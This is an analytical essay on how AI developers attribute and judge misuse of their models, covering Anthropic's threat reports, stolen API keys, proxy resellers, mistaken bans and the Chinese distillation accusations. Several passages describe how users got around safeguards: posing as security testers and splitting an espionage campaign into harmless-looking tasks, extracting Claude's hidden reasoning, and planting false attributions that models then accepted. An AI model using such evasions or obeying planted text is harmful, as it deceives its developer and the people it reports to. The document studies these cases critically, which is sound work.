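Investigators used to treat skill as evidence of who was responsible. According to Otto, sophisticated operations looked like the work of states, and crude ones like the work of amateurs or petty criminals. If Anthropic is right that this no longer holds, sophistication now has a lower likelihood ratio in favor of a state. Suppose a complex campaign was once 20 times as probable from a state agency as from a lone hacker, and is now only twice as probable. Seeing one would once have multiplied the odds that an agency rather than a lone hacker was responsible by 20, and should now only double them.

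Anthropic's evidence comes from cases it selected as the most notable and novel. These cases show that individuals and loose criminal groups can now run large campaigns, but not how many do, and the ratio depends on that number. Some difficult parts of an operation still help identify who was behind it. Whoever made Stuxnet needed inside knowledge of a particular Iranian plant and probably centrifuges to test it on, and a language model can't supply the centrifuges. Developers should therefore give less weight to clever code and more to access, equipment and secret information.

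Code has become a less stable clue. Unit 42 considers the digital fingerprints of malware files generally longer-lasting than IP addresses. But the Russian-speaking hackers in GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it, and each new version would have had a new fingerprint.

According to Anthropic, a stolen API key disguises the thief as its owner, can be resold, and leaves the victim to pay for the computing. Criminals that Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group, GTG-50020, switched to its victims' keys automatically as soon as it had them. The French-speaking hacktivist in GTG-50029 rotated through many keys at once, so each owner's records contained only part of the campaign. An investigator who looked at one customer at a time might have seen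 a few strange requests among thousands of normal ones. A sudden change in an account's language, tasks or network addresses can reveal a theft, and the developer should ask the owner before attributing anything to them.

Proxy services, which route or resell access to a model and hide the real user, cause similar confusion. Some depend on stolen accounts. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. The people who then used a stolen account might have no connection to its owner, the thieves or one another.

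The intermediary can be another AI developer. According to Anthropic, the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. The forwarded material included surveillance footage of a tracked individual, from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. An investigator who relied on account data alone would have blamed an AI lab for the surveillance. A threat report needs separate attributions for the lab that forwarded the request and the user responsible for its contents.

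A proxy hides the user's IP address and payment details but usually passes on what the user typed. Developers who face more stolen keys and resellers will therefore have to rely more on prompts, which are the evidence a user can most easily fake.

### Language models as investigators

Developers could also use models to identify actors. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, argue that good attribution techniques already exist but go largely unused because experts are scarce, and that AI agents could fill the gap. Agents can read far more material than a human team and don't get tired. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, built a system that takes a description of an attack, searches a collection of threat reports, and returns the most probable group with a written justification.

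AURA doesn't attach a probability to its output. It also chooses from a set of known groups, so it has no obvious way to indicate that the attacker is new or is imitating someone else. Given the early evidence on Olympic Destroyer, it might well have produced a fluent argument that Lazarus was responsible.

Tests of individual models suggest this is a real danger. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models on a wide range of investigative tasks. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5, linked activity to the right group 89% of the time and attacks to the right campaign 71% of the time. It scored only 0.68 out of 1 at detecting false flags, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. One common error was to treat superficial features, such as the use of a widely available tool, as evidence that a particular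 group was responsible. Newer models may do better on the same tasks.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged many harmless events, apparently because of unusual names and large volumes of activity.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models read 315 threat reports and extract the hacking groups, software flaws and attack techniques involved in each incident. The two low-cost models Qian mainly tested typically reported confidence above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of their answers were correct. The scoring was strict, and the models invented almost nothing. About two thirds of the errors were names that a report mentioned only as background. A more advanced model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had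 the same problem.

Qian then added one false sentence to each report that blamed the incident on a different organisation. One low-cost model accepted the false attribution in 73% of 45 cases and the other in 96%. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol. Extracting a name from a finished report is also easier to score than attributing a live attack. Still, a developer's investigators read material that suspects have written, and a suspect can insert a false attribution into it.

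Models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. Three did about as well as chance but reported an average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported only 67% confidence. A developer therefore can't correct every model's reported confidence by the same amount. It would have to test each model on cases where the developer already knows the answer.

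Asking the same model several times is no substitute for such a test. When models accepted the name of a software flaw that Qian had planted and that was unrelated to the incident, they gave it again in about 89% of repeated runs. As with the server and the targets in the invented example, five matching answers from one model about one report are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

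## How far can a developer judge what a user intended?

A developer can identify a user correctly and still misjudge what the user was trying to do. Threat reports make four kinds of claim about purpose and often run them together:

1. what the user asked the model for;
2. what the user said it was for;
3. what the user meant to do with it;
4. what the user's sponsor wanted.

A prompt is direct evidence only of what the user asked for and the purpose they stated. Suppose someone types, "I manage this building. How do I open this lock without a key?" The developer can tell from the log that the user asked about the lock and claimed to be the manager. But a manager, a burglar or a novelist could have typed the same words, so the developer has to infer which of them did. A sponsor's wishes are even harder to establish, because the sponsor usually didn't type any of the prompts.

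### Same prompt, different purpose

A single conversation can reveal very little about what a user intended. In the GTG-15001 case, a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception. The software around the chats revealed more. It tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot and had a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app, and an honest companion app would have little use for either feature.

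Intent is similarly hard to judge in security testing, because a tester with a company's permission probes its website in much the same way as a criminal, and the developer can't see the contract that gives permission. Even a real record of honest work may not show what a user intended. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws, from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, those companies might have described this person as a helpful researcher if a developer had asked.

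A novelist who wants a convincing ransom note needs the same text as an extortionist. Other activity on the account may help the developer tell them apart, since the novelist probably has chapters to edit and the extortionist may paste in a real company's stolen files.

Users probably reveal most about their intentions when they write for someone other than the model. In the Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI disrupted, the scammers had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to keep such a report alongside messages to the same victims.

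### What the Moscow buyer wanted

In GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. The case contains evidence for all four claims, but the quality of that evidence varies greatly.

| Claim | Evidence in GTG-27006 |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Emails requesting quotes, tender documents, and searches for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong |
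| What the user said it was for | Civilian biomedical work, in the case of the magnetometers |
| What the user meant to do | Briefings to the user's director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls |
| What the customers wanted | Contracts with Russian government and defence customers for some orders, and no confirmed customer for others |

The briefings are good evidence that the user meant to evade trade controls, because the user had no obvious reason to invent that for a director. They are weaker evidence that the magnetometers were for a weapon, because a Russian hospital that couldn't buy German equipment directly might use the same intermediaries. Knowing who the customer was doesn't establish what the equipment was for either, since the same user won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

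Anthropic handles much of this well. For each type of purchase, it compares the end use the user stated with the end use its investigators assessed, so readers can see where it disbelieved the user. It also admits that it could not confirm whether some customers had any tie to the Russian government or defence industry. But just before this, it concludes that the user was buying goods for resale to the Russian state and defence companies, and it doesn't limit that claim to particular orders. The evidence supports the claim only for some of the goods.

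### Biologists who may have meant no harm

Intent is hardest to judge in the biology section of Anthropic's report, which describes five cases of scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". "Could support" describes what the research makes possible, and it would be true of much vaccine research. The phrase is therefore consistent with Anthropic's disclaimer that it does not assert any intent to harm.

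The rest of the report is worded less carefully. Its introduction presents all the case studies as coming from operations in which "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity", and lists biology as one of seven areas. The biology section's title refers to "biological misuse". "Misuse" is accurate if it means breaking Anthropic's rules, which the users did by getting around its regional restrictions, but most readers will probably take it to mean something worse.

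Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users tend to be unsophisticated, while sophisticated ones disguise their intent with plausible requests. This is probably right, but it means that a developer can't rule out malice just because a prompt looks innocent. If it counts threatening prompts as evidence of malice and harmless ones as evidence of concealed malice, it can't use prompts to judge intent and needs other evidence.

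Some of the other evidence is weak too. Several of the scientists hid their location, but anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do that to use Claude, whatever their purpose. One researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the biological agents vague in progress reports. That is more suspicious, although a scientist worried about rivals might do the same.

Anthropic gave more weight to where the research would happen. One grant application appeared to come from civilian researchers but was for work at a military institute, on changes that could make a virus more dangerous. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this concerning in an interview for Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but added, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The location alone doesn't show that it was,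 because armies also pay for vaccine research to protect soldiers from disease.

A developer could be certain of a scientist's intentions without knowing the sponsor's. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An investigator who had read all their correspondence might have correctly concluded that they meant no harm, and still missed the weapons programme.

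Press coverage of these cases ranged from careful to plainly wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) kept the word "possible" before "biological weapons development" in its headline. For the Associated Press, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, wrote of "bad actors" and "malicious activity", which is close to Anthropic's introduction. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated as fact that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". A disclaimer in the middle of the section was not enough to prevent even an expert reviewer from reading the cases that way.

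### When most of the suspects are innocent

Developers find many suspicious accounts with classifiers, which are automatic filters that flag certain content. When malicious users are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a developer has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches all 100, but it also flags 1% of innocent users (its false-positive rate), or 9,999 of the 999,900. Of the 10,099 people it flags, only 100, or about 1%, are malicious.

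Human review helps a lot. If reviewers keep all 100 malicious users and clear 99% of the innocent ones, about 100 innocent users remain flagged, so a user who is still flagged is about as likely to be malicious as innocent. But this estimate assumes that reviewers and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. Reviewers who read the same prompts as the classifier will probably misjudge the same users, such as a security tester whose work looks exactly like an attack.

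The result depends heavily on how common malicious users are in the group. If the same classifier ran on 1,000 users of whom 100 were malicious, it would flag only nine innocent people, and 92% of those it flagged would be malicious. Searching only among users who already look suspicious therefore helps if malicious users are more common among them. Anthropic did something like this when it examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable potential for harm as well as good. So a link to such an institution did not by itself make it likely that the research was dual-use, let alone that the scientist meant harm.

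Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that result, since it weakens the impression that the five cases give. The television station KEYT reported that the 35 efforts involved "potentially concerning activity". Anthropic had used that phrase in the previous sentence, about its findings in general. KEYT's readers would not learn that most of the science was ordinary.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

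Developers sometimes ban people by mistake. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 notice in which OpenAI said it had restored access for "incorrectly suspended users". Later that month, according to a forum post titled *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, OpenAI wrote to one customer, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access." OpenAI gave no cause in either message, so the errors may have been technical faults rather than misjudgements about misuse.

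Other users blame the classifiers. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says that OpenAI closed their account after they pasted in CVs from applicants for offensive security jobs, then rejected their appeal with a standard message. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, developers say they lost their account for testing their own app. These accounts are one-sided, and a real attacker would tell the same story. They are still plausible. A CV that lists hacking skills, for example, contains many of the words that a hacking classifier would be built to detect.

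Users can also be banned because their account is linked to the wrong one. Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) describes a wave of ChatGPT bans in November 2026 that mainly affected resold, shared and mass-registered accounts. Many users said they had followed the rules and that the system had connected them to accounts already banned. OpenAI's support staff explained how to appeal but not why it had closed the accounts.

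Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts and received 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700, or about 3%, succeeded (Anthropic, 2026, January edition). The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at admitting them.

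Neither figure is an error rate, because the totals cover every kind of ban and only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Someone running thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban, and an innocent user might switch to a competitor instead of appealing. A developer could learn more by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

Public attention also seems to help users get a suspension reversed, though most people whose appeals are rejected don't have a large audience. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent tool OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. He regained access within hours, after posting about the ban to a large audience (*Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude*, 2026).

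### Acting on suspicion

A developer can reply that it has to protect other people and can't wait for proof. Volz reports that Anthropic erred on the side of caution in the biology cases because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. That is a good argument for a low threshold for bans. For example, if leaving a malicious user active does 19 times as much harm as banning an innocent one, a ban does more good than harm on average whenever the chance of malice is above 5%.

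A developer needs more confidence to accuse a user publicly than to ban them. It has already closed the account, so naming the user helps only by warning others or making sanctions possible. A false accusation is also harder to reverse than a mistaken ban. If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the developer should be at least 80% sure before it publishes a name. In the example of a million users, the classifier's flag alone (1%) would not justify a ban or an accusation, and a flag that survived human review (50%) would justify only a ban.

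Developers can take the argument from severe consequences too far. If the feared harm is a pandemic, almost any suspicion seems to justify a ban, and a developer could end up excluding every virologist. The case for a ban depends on how much harm it would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the user could do. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, the operator returned within days, and the platform went on to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. An honest scientist who obeys a ban, however, loses the tool completely.

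Often a developer doesn't need to judge intent. Anthropic closed the accounts of two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins because it could establish from the records that they had evaded its regional restrictions. For the hardest cases, it proposes offering advanced biological capabilities only to verified users, since it doesn't think a classifier can reliably identify intent in this kind of research. Verification would require checking a user's identity and institution, which is easier than judging their intentions, but it would disadvantage independent researchers and small laboratories.

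Developers need a separate threshold for reporting to the authorities. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names from the public, partly because naming them could expose them to harm, but it shared its findings on the virologists' platform with government authorities and other AI labs. A government can investigate further, so a developer has reason to tell it about suspicions too weak to publish. But a government can also put a scientist on a watchlist or refuse them a visa, and a scientist who never learns of the report cannot challenge it. A developer that reports such a case should therefore include the same caveat about intent that it would publish.

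## What happened when developers' attributions were disputed?

A user who loses an account can appeal to the developer privately, but a government or company named publicly usually has to respond publicly. Two of Anthropic's attributions led to public disputes. In November 2025 it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the hacking campaign it calls GTG-1002, and during 2026 it accused a growing list of Chinese AI labs of illicit distillation.

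### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped a campaign against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

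Anthropic published two versions of the case on 13 November and sounded surer in one of them. In the web summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it assessed "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. In the full report of the same name, it stated this as fact, without a confidence rating or likelihood. Specialists were most likely to read the full report, so they got the less careful wording.

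In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the same case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That sounds weaker than "high confidence", but the report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general, so the difference may only be one of style. Anthropic didn't explain whether its judgement had changed, as an American intelligence analyst would have had to.

The full report contains no evidence for the attribution, and some of its details make attribution harder. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, which left investigators little custom malware to compare with that of known groups. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access to additional teams. This suggests an organisation of some size, but contractors also have teams, and criminals often sell access to one another.

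In an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave some reasons for the attribution. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. Their targets matched what the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared not to work during a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence.

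The pause for the holiday is better evidence that the operators were in China than the working hours are, because other places in China's time zone don't observe all its holidays. But some observe a few of them, and CyberScoop doesn't name this one. Neither the hours nor the holiday helps distinguish a ministry from a private company, since both close at the weekend, and a contractor might well choose the same targets as a ministry.

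The remaining reason, the overlap with earlier groups, could be strong evidence. But Klein did not name the groups or describe what they shared with GTG-1002, and the overlap is only as reliable as the earlier attributions. The published reasons therefore support the claim that professionals in China ran the campaign, but the claim that it was state-sponsored depends mainly on the overlap and on whatever Klein held back.

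### What the critics disputed

Most of the criticism concerned the technical evidence in Anthropic's report and its claims about AI, rather than its attribution of the attacks to China. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the report "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubts that the hackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does.

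According to The Stack, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn thought Anthropic's report "smells like bullshit" and listed the domains, file hashes, phishing addresses, email dates and tool names that a threat report normally contains. Defenders want these details mainly to search their own networks, but another security company could also have used them to check the claimed overlap with Chinese groups. Leaving them out therefore weakened the attribution as well as the warning. Another consultant quoted by The Stack, "Kostas T", did criticize the lack of support for the attribution, writing that Anthropic had not given "a single IOC [indicator of compromise] or attribution hint".

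Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. That answers Beaumont's complaint for the organisations that received them. Outsiders would have learned something only if a recipient had checked the indicators and said publicly that it agreed with Anthropic, and none seems to have done so. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also believed that hackers linked to China were using language models, but it released indicators and gave reasons for its "high degree of confidence", including nonsensical decisions that a human would have been unlikely to make.

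Two of the objections were about who was responsible. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more likely build its own system than use an American model whose developer was watching for misuse. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

It is reasonable to argue that if Chinese state hackers would rarely choose Claude, its use is evidence against their involvement. But they probably choose American models more often than Saade supposed. By early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had already found two groups affiliated with the Chinese state using ChatGPT, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several Chinese operators with apparent state customers who used Claude. Saade's own explanation, that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them, would change only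 the motive and still make China responsible. An imitator who wanted Anthropic to blame China would be a real alternative and could easily fake the working hours and the holiday, but nobody has published evidence of one.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives. When US senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the attack, LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour Anthropic over developers of open models. Meta released open models itself, so LeCun had an interest too. His remark is a reason to want more evidence from Anthropic, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong about the hackers.

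Anthropic corrected one fact in its web summary on 14 November, the day after publication. It added a note quoting both the original wording, that the AI made "thousands of requests per second", and the corrected wording, "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If "multiple" means fewer than ten, the first version overstated the speed at least two hundredfold. The error did not affect the attribution, but it mattered for the claim that the attack was largely autonomous, which Anthropic supported partly by arguing that no human could work so fast. A few requests per second is still too fast for someone typing, but an ordinary script could send them at that rate.

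The Express Tribune reports that Beijing denied involvement when international media asked. A denial is weak evidence, since a government would issue one whether or not it was responsible.

Later events made Anthropic's account of the attack more plausible but did not confirm who was behind it. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen criminals, hacktivists and lone individuals run campaigns in much the same way. If anything, this weakens the case that a state was responsible. In November 2025 Anthropic had described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, on a scale typical of national governments, but ten months later it thought sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was responsible. No government or security company appears to have published independent evidence that the group was Chinese or state-sponsored.

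### How others retold the claim

Many more people read about GTG-1002 than read Anthropic's report, and the accounts differed in the certainty of the claim and the number of victims. They included the entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that security teams use as a reference, and a cryptocurrency site's article, *Anthropic flags first documented China‑backed AI‑orchestrated espionage*.

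| Account | Who was responsible | How certain | What happened to the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web summary | A Chinese state-sponsored group | "High confidence" | About 30 attacked, "a small number" breached |
| Anthropic, full report | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Stated as fact | About 30 attacked, "a handful" breached |
| MITRE ATT&CK | A "China nexus espionage actor" | "Likely" | Operations "at approximately 30 entities" |
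| heise online | A group funded by the Chinese government | "Highly likely" | About 30 attacked, attack "prevented" |
| CyberScoop | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Reported as Anthropic's claim | "At least 30" breached |
| Cryptocurrency site | A Chinese state-sponsored group | "Without the shadow of a doubt" | About 30 infiltrated, "a few" attacks successful |

On the American scale "likely" means 55–80%, and on the British scale "highly likely" means 80–90%. The cryptocurrency site's phrase suggests a probability close to 100%. All three writers were apparently paraphrasing "high confidence" and treated it as a likelihood, much as readers did in Irwin and Mandel's experiments. Anthropic could have prevented much of the variation by giving a probability range.

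The descriptions of the group changed too. MITRE's "China nexus" doesn't specify whether the government paid for or directed the work. Heise's "funded" is narrower than "state-sponsored", which also covers a government that gives orders without paying. Heise published its article in German before translating it, so the wording changed language twice.

Some news reports misstated the number of victims, although Anthropic had been clear about it. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, which implies three to five break-ins. CyberScoop's figure of "at least 30" is therefore six to ten times too high, though the rest of its article is careful and gives the best public account of Anthropic's evidence. Heise understated the number, since the hackers did get into some of the organisations before Anthropic stopped them.

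### The distillation accusations

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller and cheaper one on a larger one's output. Anthropic objects when another lab does this to Claude covertly and without permission. Claude is not for sale in China, so a Chinese lab that wants to distil it has to use a proxy service or accounts with false identities.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By this count, DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic gave no dates for these figures.

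Anthropic had "high confidence" in each attribution, and this time it listed its evidence for each lab. Some of the accounts it linked to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which is good evidence that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic connected them with DeepSeek by tracing request metadata (information sent along with a prompt) to specific researchers there. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases it also had support from industry partners, which it did not name.

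If the metadata contained something like a work email address, it would be far stronger evidence of who employed the users than anything Anthropic disclosed about GTG-1002. But Anthropic did not reveal what the metadata was, so readers can't judge how rare the match was or how easily someone could have forged it. Some of the other details are weaker evidence. For example, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A lab seeking the best training material would do that, but so would the customers of any reseller.

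The exchange counts are probably less certain than the names. Anthropic said that proxy services mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Investigators must therefore decide which requests came from the lab. They must also infer the purpose of each request, because a lab might send Claude thousands of prompts to compare it with its own model. Anthropic argues that tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability show an attempt to train on the answers. That is convincing for 13 million exchanges but less so for DeepSeek's 150,000, although in many of those DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is more useful for training than for comparison.

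### From three labs to seven

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

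In September Anthropic extended its accusations to seven labs, again with "high confidence". It gave totals for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
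| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | None given | None given | |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's, assuming that "May to July" covers all three months. The daily comparison may also be misleading, because Anthropic does not explain why it chose those 14 days, and they may have been DeepSeek's busiest.

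The two figures for Alibaba also need explaining. They overlap, so they can't be added together. If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the earlier rate of 640,000 a day, and not far below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Alibaba's operators may have sharply increased their activity around the time Anthropic was accusing them in Washington, or Anthropic may have later found traffic that it had missed in June. Anthropic could have resolved this with a brief explanation.

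Anthropic's September evidence consists mostly of detailed descriptions of what the labs did, such as how Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning. The labs saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Such details suggest the investigators could see a lot of the labs' work. But Anthropic rarely explains how it knew which lab it was looking at, although it had at least outlined this in February.

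The seven labs also did different things. SenseTime used Claude to write software for distillation, but the transcripts it used, by Anthropic's account, came from data vendors, who had bought or logged other people's conversations. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic concluded that the purpose was to collect conversations for training, because the service offered only American models, not MiniMax's own. But a company that only wanted to make money from Chinese customers who can't buy Claude would offer the same models. Anthropic hedged its conclusion with "suggests", but a reader who sees only "seven labs" and "high confidence" will miss the hedge.

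### What the American agencies added

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

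Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so they evidently did not just copy it. But their agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems if they relied on Anthropic's logs for what had happened to Claude. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, and the agencies may have started from those findings. The agencies have other sources, including intercepted communications, but the advisory's summary does not separate what they learned themselves from what the developers told them.

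The agencies stated as fact that the companies were responsible, but said only that the companies "likely" acted "with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts do, they saw a 55–80% chance that the government knew. A government can know about the distillation without directing it or paying for it, so the advisory does not support calling the campaigns state-sponsored.

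A company can be based in China without the government's backing, but news reports often blurred this distinction. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the country as the culprit, although the article lists the six companies. In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors".

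Some news outlets also changed the wording of the offence. Anthropic had written in February that the labs "illicitly" extracted Claude's capabilities, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Hacker News (2026) changed this to "illegally", and Fortune (2026) wrote that the labs had allegedly "violated corporate law". Breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime, although using stolen credit cards to do it would be. Some journalists were more careful. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described "efforts by Chinese AI firms it accused" of trying to copy Claude, which made clear that the claim was Anthropic's.

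### How the accused replied

The named companies appear to have said little in public about the details. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by publication. Silence is almost no evidence either way, since a lawyer would probably recommend it to an innocent company too. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and, according to TechRadar, said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

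The fullest reply came from a commentator, Tian Feng, quoted by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological hegemony and said distillation was common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but its complaint is about fake accounts and a lack of permission, which Tian's argument does not address. Tian was also connected to the dispute as a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list less than three months later.

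### When the accuser is a competitor

Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and it has used the accusations to argue for policy. In the February post, it argued that distillation reinforces the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) mentioned this argument in its opening sentence. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that current export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, so when Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba, it was in effect asking for new measures.

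A commercial interest of this kind doesn't alter the logs, but it affects how much people who can't see them should trust an accusation. Suppose a neutral investigator would publicly accuse 80% of guilty labs and 5% of innocent ones. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a lab was guilty should raise that to 94% after hearing the accusation. If a commercial interest made the investigator less careful, so that it accused 20% of innocent labs instead of 5%, the reader should go up only to 80%. The interest matters less as the developer publishes more of its evidence, because readers can judge that evidence for themselves.

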